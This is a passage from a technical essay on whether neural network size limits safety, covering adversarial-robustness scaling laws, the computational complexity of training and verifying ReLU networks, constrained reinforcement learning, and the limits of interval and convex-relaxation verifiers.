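At λ = 6, the usual setting, doubling the width from 5 to 10 brought no gain. The wider network was slightly more accurate on ordinary images, but an attack could change its answer on more of them. A larger λ corrected this, and the widest network then did best. Wu and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem whose upper limit on a network's local Lipschitz constant (how steeply its output can change) grows with the square root of its width. This does not prove that the constant itself must grow, but in their measurements it was larger for wider networks.

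Li and colleagues conjecture that robust accuracy falls on new images because practical networks lack expressive power. Against AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, Wu and colleagues' 34-layer network of width 10 scored 54.7%, while a 28-layer network of the same width scored 60.0% after training with additional unlabelled images. Since the shallower network did better with more data, a lack of expressive power cannot account for all of the deeper network's errors.

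von Berg and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons until they classified at least 99% of the training images correctly. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, class stability rose with width. For the eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10 it then levelled off, which they expected because even the best possible classifier has a limited average distance to its boundary. The narrowest of these networks never reached 99%. This does not contradict Wu and colleagues, who measured the share of images on which the answer held within a fixed radius, and whose training objective weighed stability against accuracy.

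The largest of these studies fitted a formula to the effect of size. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained CIFAR-10 networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial images. Each colour value could change by up to 8/255 of its range. Their formula for the error under attack has the form

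L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants for a given image quality. A larger network reduces only the first term. More images reduce the second, and neither affects E. With good artificial images, the best use of extra computing power was to increase N and D at similar rates. Many earlier networks were far from this balance. With the same computing budget as the previous record holder, a network a third of its size scored one percentage point higher.

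Their best network withstood AutoAttack on 74% of the test images, three points above the previous record, while the best accuracy on undisturbed images was already close to 100%. The 74% score covers only a fixed set of attacks, and only a verifier can prove that no other permitted disturbance would succeed. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90% no matter how much N and D increase. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

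Bartoldson and colleagues then showed people the disturbed images that had fooled their best network, and estimated from this small study that human accuracy also levels off near 90%. In about a tenth of cases, the disturbance had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. For example, not everyone recognised the horse in one disturbed picture. On such images, a network can satisfy the specification only by giving a label that people would reject. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore propose limiting the specification to disturbances that leave the original label valid.

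## If training finds no safe network, is the architecture to blame?

A failed training run shows only that one method, starting from one set of weights, did not reach weights that meet the specification. To blame the architecture, an engineer has to show that no suitable weights exist, and nobody knows a fast procedure that can determine this for every architecture.

### How hard is it to decide whether suitable weights exist?

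Even fitting a finite list of examples exactly is very hard in general. Suppose a network has one hidden ReLU neuron and computes a·max(0, wx + b) + c. For it to output 5 at x = 2, either 2w + b ≥ 0 and a(2w + b) + c = 5, or 2w + b < 0 and c = 5. Each new example adds a pair of alternatives like this. Suitable weights exist if some real numbers a, b, c and w satisfy one alternative from every pair.

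These conditions are polynomial equations and inequalities. The problem of deciding whether such a system has a solution is called the existential theory of the reals, and ∃ℝ is the class of all problems that a computer can quickly translate into it. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) explains that ∃ℝ contains NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most researchers believe that ∃ℝ is strictly larger, since its solutions may involve irrational numbers, which nobody can write out in full.

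*Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) proves that deciding whether a given architecture can fit given data is as hard as any problem in ∃ℝ. The paper illustrates how hard such problems can be with the example of finding the smallest square that can hold eleven squares of side 1. A modest list of polynomial conditions describes this problem, yet mathematicians knew only that the side lies between about 3.788 and 3.878.

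That proof uses an artificial pattern of connections. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) proves the same result for ordinary fully connected networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Some lists of whole-number examples can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights.

These results describe the worst case, and Bertschinger and colleagues note that good practical methods may still exist. The hard cases also need a network that is small compared with its data, because with more hidden neurons than examples, an exact fit always exists unless two examples contradict each other. Abrahamsen and colleagues leave open whether the problem stays as hard when a small error is acceptable, as it is when a specification has a margin. Gradient descent cannot prove that no solution exists, however long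 it runs, but Abrahamsen and colleagues point out that solvers for NP-complete problems often can.

### Adding "for every input"

A safety specification usually covers infinitely many inputs, so the question is whether a single set of weights gives an acceptable output for every input. Over the real numbers, questions of this form belong to a class one level above ∃ℝ. Schaefer and colleagues report that researchers have identified only a few of the hardest problems at that level.

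Myrisiotis (2026), in *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset*, studies a version of the problem in which the builder is given a list of numbers, a limit on the number of neurons and a target behaviour. The builder may connect the neurons in any way that avoids loops, but may use each number only once, as a weight or a bias. Deciding whether such a network can match even two examples is NP-complete.

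Matching a given logic circuit on every input of zeros and ones is harder. This problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that involve deciding whether some choice passes a simple check against every possible challenge. Researchers believe such problems would remain intractable even if a verifier could check any proposed network instantly. The result holds even with a limit of four neurons. Staying within 1 of a given ReLU network everywhere on a cube is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even with no hidden neurons and a stock of identical numbers.

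Requiring a property to hold for every input does not always make the problem this much harder. If the network must equal a given ReLU network at every real input, and the limit on neurons is fixed, a manageable list of test inputs is enough to tell all the candidate networks apart. The problem is then in a lower complexity class.

An engineer faces the opposite situation, with a fixed layout and weights that can take any value. The logic circuits in Myrisiotis's proof are hard to match only because the supply of weights is limited, and they are easy to match when the weights are unrestricted. So the proof doesn't settle how hard the engineer's question is. Myrisiotis also cites a proof by Doron-Arad and Mossel that is closer to practice. It shows that fitting examples with a given architecture is NP-complete when the weights have a limited number of digits.

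### Small networks that training rarely finds

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A ReLU network with 25 hand-written parameters can compute one step of the game perfectly. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, trained the same architecture from 64 random starting points on a million examples each, and only 3 runs learned the rule. They also trained the smallest architectures that can compute several steps, and none of those runs succeeded.

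At a success rate of 3 in 64, ten runs in a row would all fail 62% of the time. An engineer would need 63 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

Wider networks are easier to train. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) reports that the success rate exceeded one half only at three times the minimal width, with 69 parameters. The paper explains this with the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network succeeds because its random starting weights happen to include a small subnetwork that trains well. Three separate copies of the minimal network would raise the success rate only to about 13%, but a wider network also contains subnetworks that combine neurons from different copies.

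If the hypothesis is right, an engineer can train a large network and then prune it by removing the connections that contribute little. Another method, distillation, trains a small network to imitate the large one. Either method may produce a small network that direct training would have missed.

The training data matters too. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) kept the minimal architecture, changed the examples, and found that a single well-chosen grid could be enough for the network to learn the rule.

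### When the training objective is at fault

Developers often train for safety by subtracting a penalty for violations from the score. This can miss a suitable network even if training always finds the best total. Suppose an architecture can compute only three driving policies:

| Policy | Score | Runs that break a safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 10% |
| Careful | 3 | 4% |
| Parked | 0 | 0% |

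The specification requires a score of at least 3 and violations in at most 5% of runs, so only "careful" meets it. Suppose we subtract w points from the score for each percentage point of violations. If w is below 1, "fast" has the best total, and if w is above 1, "parked" does. At exactly 1, those two tie at 0 and "careful" gets −1, so "careful" never has the best total, whatever the penalty weight.

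The problem changes if the architecture can also choose at random. Driving fast in 40% of runs and staying parked in the rest gives an average score of 4 with violations in 4% of runs, which is acceptable. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove a general version of this in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. If the class contains every randomised policy, and some policy meets the requirements with some margin, then the best choice of penalty weights gives the same value as the constrained problem. The requirements must concern averages over many steps or runs. Sometimes driving fast wouldn't help with a specification that forbids all violations.

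Even then, the right weight does not guarantee the right policy. At w = 1, the mixture ties with "fast" and "parked", so training could return any of them. The same problem arises with neural networks. In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) prove that at least one of the networks with the best total nearly meets the guarantee, but the others may not.

A different objective can remove the tie. *AL-CoLe* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a steeper penalty on the amount by which a network misses each requirement. "Careful" misses neither requirement, so it scores best once the penalty is steep enough. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the method converges to solutions that meet the requirements.

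### How much does a limited architecture cost?

Paternain and colleagues also bound the reward that a policy loses because its architecture is limited. The bound uses four quantities:

- ε measures how coarse the architecture is. For every possible policy, some setting of the weights gives action probabilities that differ from that policy's by at most ε in total, in every state.
- γ is the discount factor, a number below 1. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as one now.
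- B is the largest size of any reward in a single step.
- Λ is the sum of the "prices" of the requirements. Each price is the rate at which the best achievable reward falls as that requirement gets stricter.

If rewards and requirements are discounted averages per step, the loss compared with the best policy of any size is at most

B·(1 + Λ)·ε/(1 − γ)

The reasoning resembles the margin argument of Ferlez and Shoukry. We tighten every requirement by B·ε/(1 − γ) and take the best policy that still meets them all. We then replace it with the closest policy the architecture can compute. The replacement changes each average by at most B·ε/(1 − γ), so the original requirements still hold. Tightening worsens the objective by at most Λ·B·ε/(1 − γ), and the replacement worsens it by at most another B·ε/(1 − γ).

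For B = 1, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.0001 and Λ = 5, the loss is at most 0.06 per step. If meeting the requirements sacrifices a lot of reward and Λ is 50, the bound rises to 0.51. If no policy of any size can meet the tightened requirements, Λ is infinite and the bound gives no information.

The printed theorem applies the same formula to discounted totals, which are 1/(1 − γ) times as large as averages, so the bound needs another factor of 1/(1 − γ). For example, suppose every policy in an architecture has at least a 0.1% chance per step of a fatal mistake, which corresponds to ε = 0.002. The reward is 1 per step before the mistake and −1 per step after it. With γ = 0.99 and no other requirements, the best total falls from 100 to about 82, a loss of about 18. The printed formula allows a loss of only 0.2, while the corrected one allows 20.

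The theorem concerns what the architecture can represent and assumes that training finds it. Paternain and colleagues separated the effects of architecture and training in a small simulation. An agent had to reach a goal across one of two bridges while avoiding the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When the policy could set action probabilities separately for each cell of the grid, an exact search closed the gap to the best possible value, and gradient steps closed it more slowly. The researchers then forced blocks of neighbouring cells to share the same probabilities. The gap grew with the size of the blocks, and with very large blocks the architecture prevented the agent from learning a successful policy at all.

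For learning from examples, *The empirical duality gap of constrained statistical learning* (2020) gives a similar bound with a second term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. A richer architecture reduces the first term but increases the second, so it also needs more data. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) prove in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* that adding requirements does not, in principle, increase the number of examples needed for learning. But they warn that even finding neural network weights that meet the requirements on the training data may be hard. Their guarantee for new data also allows violations on a small share of inputs, whereas a strict safety specification allows none.

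### Writing the weights directly

Anyone who can write down suitable weights doesn't need training to find them. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) gave two language models a formal description of a task and asked them to write all the weights of a policy network. The program Storm then computed the probability that each policy met its requirement.

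The method works because ReLU neurons can express exact rules. For a whole-number input f, such as the fuel level, max(0, f − 3) − max(0, f − 4) equals 1 if f is at least 4 and 0 otherwise. Another neuron can combine several such conditions, and a large weight on its output then selects the action.

In all 18 runs on three tasks, the first network the models wrote achieved the best possible probability. In a harder test, a taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. Each of the six runs ended with a network of two hidden layers of 32 neurons that did this with probability 1. The models had earlier written six networks only to complete the jobs, and two of those broke the fuel rule every time. All twelve networks had the same architecture, so size does not explain those two failures.

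In one of the six runs, accuracy was a poor guide to whether the network met the fuel rule. The first network chose the best action in only 37.9% of states, yet it met the rule with probability 1 because the taxi never reached most of the other states. Corrections based on a list of best actions raised the accuracy to 98.4%, but the network then met the rule with probability 0. After one round of feedback from Storm, it met the rule again.

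Gross did not train the same networks by gradient descent, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would have failed. The method also needs an exact model of the environment, and the largest one had 16,496 states. Long matrices caused errors even at this scale, where 40 of the 95 answers had the wrong shape. A language model's failure to write suitable weights also would not prove that none exist.

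### Are safe networks too rare to find?

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) offers a more general reason for training to fail. Yao claims that the weights of robustly safe ReLU networks have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space of all possible weights. If so, a random draw would never produce a safe network, whatever the architecture's size.

The two-neuron brake controller, 1 − |x|, is a counterexample. If each of its seven parameters changes by up to 0.1, in any combination, the output stays above 0.07 where the brake must be on and below −0.02 where it must be off. The safe parameter settings therefore include a seven-dimensional cube with sides of 0.2, which has positive volume.

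If some network meets a specification with a strict margin over a closed and bounded set of inputs, then the set of safe weights for its architecture has positive volume. The output changes continuously with the weights, so the network still meets the specification after any small enough change to them.

Yao concludes that there are unsafe weights arbitrarily close to every safe setting, but this contradicts Yao's own observation that the safety margin is a continuous function of the weights. The proof starts from weights whose margin exceeds the required value and moves them until the margin is too small. By continuity, all weights close enough to the starting point are also safe, so the move cannot be arbitrarily short. Yao's claim that a training path almost never meets the safe set and a related lower bound on risk after learning both assume that the safe set is thin, so they lose their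 support too.

Yao also drew 50,000 linear policies at random and found that 0.372% had a hazard probability below the threshold of 1%. That is 186 policies, or about one in every 269. Yao presents this as evidence for the measure-zero result, but a random sample from a set of measure zero would contain none. (These policies are simpler than ReLU networks, and a 1% hazard is a loose standard of safety.)

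A second claim is that safe policies become double-exponentially rare as a system becomes more expressive. A system that reads 10 bits has 1,024 possible inputs, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible yes-or-no policies. If exactly one is safe, its share is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. But Yao measures expressiveness by the number of possible inputs, not bits. With m possible inputs there are 2ᵐ policies, so that share shrinks only exponentially.

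The assumption that only one policy is safe matters more. If the specification fixes the answer on only 20 of the 1,024 inputs, about one policy in a million meets it. This share depends on how many answers the specification fixes, so adding neurons to a network that can already compute every policy on the 1,024 inputs does not change the share.

Training does not pick policies at random. In five of Gross's six runs with the fuel rule, the first network written already met the rule. That would be extremely unlikely if training chose at random and safe policies were as rare as Yao's count implies.

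The volume argument is partly right, because safe weights can be rare. If the brake network's weights were drawn at random between −2 and 2, the cube of safe weights would cover only about one part in 1.3 billion of the volume. There are other safe weights outside the cube, but random search still becomes hopeless as requirements multiply and margins shrink. Training that ignores a specification is therefore unlikely to satisfy it. If the specification fixes an output exactly, there is no margin, and the safe weights usually have measure zero unless the architecture builds the requirement in. Yao's separate arguments about storing safety rules and verifying networks do not depend on volume. Rarity is not a sign that the architecture is small, because safe weights can be rare in a large one too.

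### Finding out whether size is the problem

Before changing the network, an engineer should check that the task is possible, for example by computing the viability kernel. Three tests then help, in this order. "Success" in the first two means that the resulting network meets the whole specification, and a good test score is not enough to show this.

| Test | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
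| Train a larger network that contains the original one | The specification is satisfiable at the larger size | Size becomes a less likely cause, and training or the specification a more likely one |
| Fit the original architecture to a known safe controller | The original architecture is large enough | The architecture may be too small, or training may have missed the weights |
| Look for a proof that no weights in the original architecture work | The architecture is to blame | The question stays open |

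The first step is to enlarge the network, because this takes little effort and often solves the practical problem. If the larger network is safe, the original may still have been large enough but harder to train, as happens with networks trained on the Game of Life. If the small size matters, the engineer can prune the larger network back to the original architecture and check whether it still meets the safety specification.

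The second test trains the network to copy the safe controller's outputs on many inputs, instead of learning by trial and error. If the network's error stays within the controller's margin everywhere, not just on the training examples, the architecture is large enough. The engineer can also try writing the weights by hand or with a language model. A poor copy of one controller is weak evidence that the architecture is too small, because a different safe controller may be easier to represent.

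Only the third test, which requires a proof, can show that the architecture is to blame. The proof may work by counting the pieces the output needs, comparing the network's width with the number of inputs, or using a solver to rule out every machine with too few states.

In the brake example, a chain of single neurons fails the second test because its error in approximating 1 − |x| reaches at least 0.75 somewhere between −1.5 and 1.5, which exceeds the margin of 0.5. This error bound doesn't rule out the chain matching some other safe controller, but the proof that every such chain is monotone does.

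## Is there always a network whose safety can be proved?

A fast method can fail to prove that a safe network is safe, as the brake example showed. An architecture may therefore include safe networks but none that the method can prove safe. A complete verifier can prove any safe network safe given enough time, but it may take too long for large networks.

### How interval analysis works

Interval analysis starts with a range for each input and calculates a range for every neuron in turn. Adding the ranges [a, b] and [c, d] gives [a + c, b + d]. Multiplying a range by a number multiplies both ends, and swaps them if the number is negative. A ReLU replaces any negative end with 0. The true output always lies in the final range, but that range may be wider than necessary because the method treats quantities as if they varied independently. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, the method gives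 x − x the range [−1, 1].

This is why only one of the two equivalent networks in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* passes. Their function equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. For x between 0 and 1, interval analysis bounds one network between 0 and 1, which is exact, and the other between 0 and 1.5. A simpler pair of networks for the same function shows the cause:

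max(0, 1 − max(0, x))  and  1 − max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1)

Let x range from 0 to 2. In the first network, the inner neuron's output lies in [0, 2], so 1 minus that output lies in [−1, 1], and the outer neuron cuts this range to [0, 1]. In the second network, the two neurons' outputs lie in [0, 2] and [0, 1], which gives a range of [−1, 2] for the network's output. This range is wider because the method adds the two neurons' ranges separately and so doesn't account for the neurons cancelling beyond x = 1.

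The brake controller 1 − |x| has the same weakness, and replacing it with 1.2 − |x| made it provable but reduced the margin. The following controller keeps the full margin of 0.5:

0.5 − max(0, x − 0.5) − max(0, −x − 0.5)

Where the brake must be on, both neurons output exactly 0, so the bounds are exact.

This change also works for the 16-neuron network that folds a track with 128 crossings. If each fold computes |z|, interval analysis gives a lower bound of 0 at every crossing, so it can't prove any of them safe. If each fold instead has a flat bottom that extends half a metre to either side, and the later folds are shifted to match, the bound at every crossing is 0.5, which proves them all safe. This requires changing only the network's biases, with no extra neurons.

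### A provable network for every continuous function

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* proves that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set, and any error δ above 0, some ReLU network has interval bounds within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs (a range for each input). So if a continuous controller satisfies a specification on a box with a margin larger than δ, interval analysis can prove that this network satisfies it too.

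The construction cuts the function's range of values into thin horizontal slices. It builds each slice from bumps that equal 1 on a block of the input space and fall to 0 just outside it, then clips their sum at 1. Clipping limits the error in each slice to the slice's height, and at most four slices contribute error.

Ordinary approximation needs about one bump per grid cell. Here a box may cover several cells, and knowing each bump's range separately doesn't prove that at least one of them is always 1. The construction therefore adds a bump for every rectangular block of cells on which the function is high enough. With 20 grid steps per input, there are 400 cells and 44,100 blocks for two inputs, and 64 million cells and about 8.6 × 10¹³ blocks for six.

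*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to most common activation functions, including the sigmoid. The activation function must either rise from one limiting value to another or be usable to build a function that does. The constructed network is somewhat smaller, but its size still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

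Both theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Hwang, Lee and colleagues prove in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) that with rounding the bounds can even be exact. With real numbers, no ReLU network for a function as simple as |x| has exact interval bounds on every box. A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so a network can in principle handle every box separately. That may take a great many neurons, since a single 16-bit input has about 470 million possible ranges between −1 and 1.

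### Why such a network is hard to construct

Wang and colleagues also show that no fast procedure can construct these networks in general, unless widely held assumptions in complexity theory are wrong. If one existed, we could take any network with outputs between 0 and 1, build its provable counterpart, and propagate the whole input space through that counterpart as one box. The result would give the original network's smallest and largest outputs to within δ.

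When a network's outputs lie between 0 and 1, estimating its largest output to within δ is trivial if δ is at least 1/2, because 1/2 is always close enough. For any smaller δ, the problem is NP-hard. A network can imitate a logical formula, so that its largest output is near 1 if some choice of values makes the formula true and near 0 otherwise. An estimate with an error below 1/2 would therefore show whether the formula can be satisfied, and deciding that is NP-complete.

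The result holds even if the starting network is already robust and a better method replaces interval analysis. But it concerns a procedure that must work for every network, whereas the brake took only a few minutes of arithmetic.

### What interval analysis cannot prove

Suppose the brake must be on whenever |x| is below 1 and off whenever it is above 1, with no gap between the two zones. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove that for every ReLU network, whatever its size, interval analysis fails to verify this on at least one range inside a zone. By continuity, the output must be 0 at both −1 and 1. They show that if a ReLU network gives the same output at two points, the interval bounds for some range strictly between them include that output. The bounds for some range inside the braking zone therefore include 0,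 so the proof fails there.

Any gap between the distances where the brake must be on and those where it must be off removes the obstacle. If the brake must be on up to a distance r < 1 and off from 2 − r onward, the controller (1 − r) − max(0, x − r) − max(0, −x − r) can be proved safe with a margin of 1 − r. Most specifications for continuous controllers need such a gap, because without it there is no margin for error at the boundary.

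Mirman and colleagues prove a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer. They place zones 2 units apart and require a proof that the output is exactly 1 or −1, alternating from zone to zone, everywhere within a distance α of each zone's centre. With ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 zones or more, no such network is provable, however many neurons it has. The track with many crossings has this layout with α = 0.5, so four crossings and the five stretches around them, nine zones in all, are too many. One hidden layer can still compute a safe output, but the proof fails because a neuron that switches on as x grows stays on, and its weight widens the bounds in every later zone, even where other neurons cancel its effect.

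A second hidden layer solves this. For a crossing at c, take

max(0, 1 − max(0, x − c − 0.5) − max(0, c − x − 0.5))

This bump is exactly 1 within half a metre of the crossing and exactly 0 at 1.5 metres or more, and interval analysis computes both values. Doubling the sum of these bumps and subtracting 1 gives a controller whose safety can be proved, with three neurons per crossing.

The theorem depends on fixing the output at each centre, which a brake does not require. If only the output's sign matters, one hidden layer with one neuron in each gap is enough, provided each new weight is large enough to outweigh the width accumulated so far. But in this construction the output has to more than triple from one zone to the next. For 128 crossings it exceeds 10¹²⁰, far more than a 32-bit floating-point number can hold.

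### The larger of two numbers

Better methods track how a neuron's output depends on its input. For example, if the input v lies between −1 and 1, max(0, v) is at least 0, at least v and at most (v + 1)/2. These three bounds enclose a triangle, which is the tightest convex relaxation that treats each neuron separately. For the original brake controller 1 − |x|, it gives the correct lower bound of 0.5 in the braking zone.

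With two inputs, exact triangle bounds are not always possible, even for a function as simple as the maximum. A network can compute the larger of x₁ and x₂ as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, which equals 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the true maximum is 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, prove that no ReLU network of any finite size computes this function with exact triangle bounds on every box.

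The proof uses a small square on the line x₁ = x₂. Because a finite network has finitely many flat pieces, the square can be chosen so that neurons inside it switch on or off only along that line. On this square, a single neuron of the form above can replace the whole network without loosening its bounds. The single neuron's upper bound is still too high, so the original network's must be too.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that relaxing neurons jointly removes this barrier. They write the network so that the hidden layer has one neuron for x₂ and another for max(0, x₁ − x₂). A relaxation that covers both neurons can use the constraint that max(0, x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂, so the two neurons sum to at most 1. An earlier multi-neuron method, which groups only neurons that can switch on or off, still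 gives a bound of 1.5. Comparing inputs one at a time extends the exact bound to the maximum of any number of inputs.

Multi-neuron relaxations also have limits. Suppose x runs from −1 to 1 and a hidden layer computes y₁ = max(0, x + 1) and y₂ = max(0, x). As x increases, the pair (y₁, y₂) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then in another from (1, 0) to (2, 1). A convex relaxation that allows (0, 0) and (2, 1) must also allow their midpoint, (1, 0.5), which the network never reaches. If the next layers compute |y₁ − 1| + |y₂ − 0.5|, the true minimum is 0.5, but every convex relaxation that works layer by layer gives a lower bound of 0 or less. Mao and colleagues prove that such errors can be arbitrarily large, even for relaxations that consider any fixed fraction of the layers together, short of all of them.

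They also prove that some network computing the same function has exact multi-neuron bounds on a given input set. Their construction adds neurons that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum. The designer would need to know these values already, so this is not a practical way to find a proof. It also doesn't require a multi-neuron method, because interval analysis gives exact bounds on that set too if the clipping neurons are placed one after the other. The example with two inputs is better evidence for multi-neuron relaxations, because they are exact on every box in that example.

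### Choosing the network and the verifier together

A designer usually needs only a bound tight enough for the specification, and clipping the output at the required limit can provide one. Suppose a network outputs a motor command y that must never exceed 1, where y is the larger of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that both lie between 0 and 1. One extra neuron can compute 1 − max(0, 1 − y), which never exceeds 1. This leaves the function unchanged because y was never above 1.

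| Network | Method | Upper bound on the command |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Interval analysis | 2 |
| Original | Triangle relaxation | 1.5 |
| Original, with x₂ as a neuron | Multi-neuron relaxation | 1 |
| With the clipping neuron | Interval analysis | 1 |

The designer can therefore obtain the proof by using a stronger verifier or by adding a neuron that the function itself does not need. The clip helps only with this one limit. If both inputs lie between 0.2 and 0.3, interval analysis still gives an upper bound of 0.4 instead of 0.3. If the limit depends on the inputs, as it does for the brake, the designer also has to build that dependence into the clip.

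For tasks such as image recognition, nobody can write the clip by hand, so developers train networks to have tight interval bounds. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) varied the width of such networks from half to 16 times a standard size. The share of training images that interval analysis could prove robust rose with width, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The bounds became slightly looser, so the gain probably came from a better fit rather than from easier analysis.

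Wider networks have not closed the accuracy gap between provably robust networks and ordinary ones. According to Hwang and colleagues, the best provably robust networks reach less than 63% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with over 99% for ordinary networks. Mirman and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the limits of interval analysis. Their theorem for networks of any depth is weak evidence for this, since it applies only when the zones touch. Where a robust classifier with a margin exists, a provable network exists too, so the remaining causes are networks that are too small, training that fails to find suitable weights, and images on which no classifier could be both robust and correct.

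If a network is already trained, using a stronger verifier can take less work than training a larger network. *(DNN)²* (2026) uses a tighter convex relaxation than earlier methods of its kind, and its bounds matched the exact ones in 95% of the cases tested. Developers who need a fast check at every training step may still prefer interval analysis and a network with more neurons than the task requires.

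## Does a larger network take longer to verify?

The time a complete verifier needs to check a single pass through a ReLU network can grow exponentially with the network's size, whichever known method it uses. In practice, parameter count is a poor predictor of that time. The number of neurons that can switch on or off within the input set matters more, as does the number of inputs that affect the output.

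### How a complete verifier splits the problem

Once we know which neurons of a ReLU network are on (passing on their weighted sum) and which are off (outputting 0), the network is a linear function of its inputs. Linear programming, a standard method, can quickly find the smallest output of a linear function over a region with flat sides. But k neurons have up to 2ᵏ on/off patterns, so checking every pattern is practical only for tiny networks.

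Branch-and-bound avoids checking most of these patterns. The verifier first quickly computes a bound on the output, for instance with a convex relaxation. If the bound is too loose to prove the specification, the verifier picks a neuron and considers two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. It bounds each case and splits again wherever the bound is still too loose. It stops when it has proved every case or found an input that violates the specification. Splitting the range of an input, as we did for the brake at x = 0, works the same way.

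The verifier needs to split only unstable neurons, whose weighted sum is positive for some inputs in the set and negative for others. A stable neuron stays on or off throughout the set, so the verifier can treat it as linear.

How hard it is to verify the 16-neuron network that folds a track with 128 crossings depends greatly on the input set. Over the whole track, all 16 neurons are unstable and the output has 256 linear pieces. Within half a metre of any one crossing, only the two neurons of the last fold are unstable, because the earlier folds lie at least 2 metres away. Splitting one of these neurons also settles the other, so two cases are enough to prove that the brake is on at that crossing. If the network had a million more neurons, all stable near the crossing, two cases would still be enough, though each would take longer to compute.

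### How hard the worst case is

In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange prove that deciding whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete. A fast method for this problem would therefore give fast methods for every problem in NP. Katz and colleagues had published the result earlier, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in the original proof and repaired them.

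The proof turns a logical formula into a network, with an input of 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". For a clause with three variables, 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) is 1 if at least one variable is true and 0 if none is. The network needs one such neuron per clause, and the clause values add up to the number of clauses only when every clause is true. Two more neurons per input can rule out fractional inputs, since max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x + ε − 1) equals ε only at x = 0 and x = 1 (for ε below 1/2). A verifier that can determine whether the network reaches the full sum can therefore determine whether the formula has a solution. The problem stays NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values.

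Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of nonlinear neurons has a fixed limit. Twenty such neurons have about a million on-off patterns and forty have about a trillion, no matter how many linear neurons the network has. Stable neurons are linear over the input set, so they add little to the difficulty.

The formula needs one input for each of its variables, so these hard networks have many inputs. Ferlez and Shoukry show in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* that, for a fixed number of inputs, the time to verify a network with one hidden layer grows only polynomially with its number of neurons. Each neuron switches along a flat boundary, which is a line if there are two inputs, and the network is linear in each region between the boundaries. A thousand lines cut the plane into at most 500,501 regions, far fewer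 than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns. But the number of inputs is the exponent of the polynomial, so with six inputs a thousand neurons can create up to about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ regions.

They prove a similar result for two-level lattice networks, where the boundaries lie where two of the network's linear functions are equal. The 722-piece lattice network from the earlier sizing example has about 260,000 pairs of functions, which could cut the plane into as many as 34 billion regions. So verification can take a very long time even when that time grows polynomially. A lattice network may also be much larger than a deep network that computes the same function. For instance, the folding network needs 16 neurons, while a lattice version would have to list 256 linear functions.

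With enough layers, verification is hard even for networks with few inputs. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that verification is NP-complete for networks with four inputs and at most four neurons per layer.

The networks in these proofs are contrived, but Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves that small random changes to their weights would not make them easy to verify, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem quickly. Similar changes do help the simplex method, a common way to solve linear programs, which explains why it is fast in practice despite its slow worst cases.

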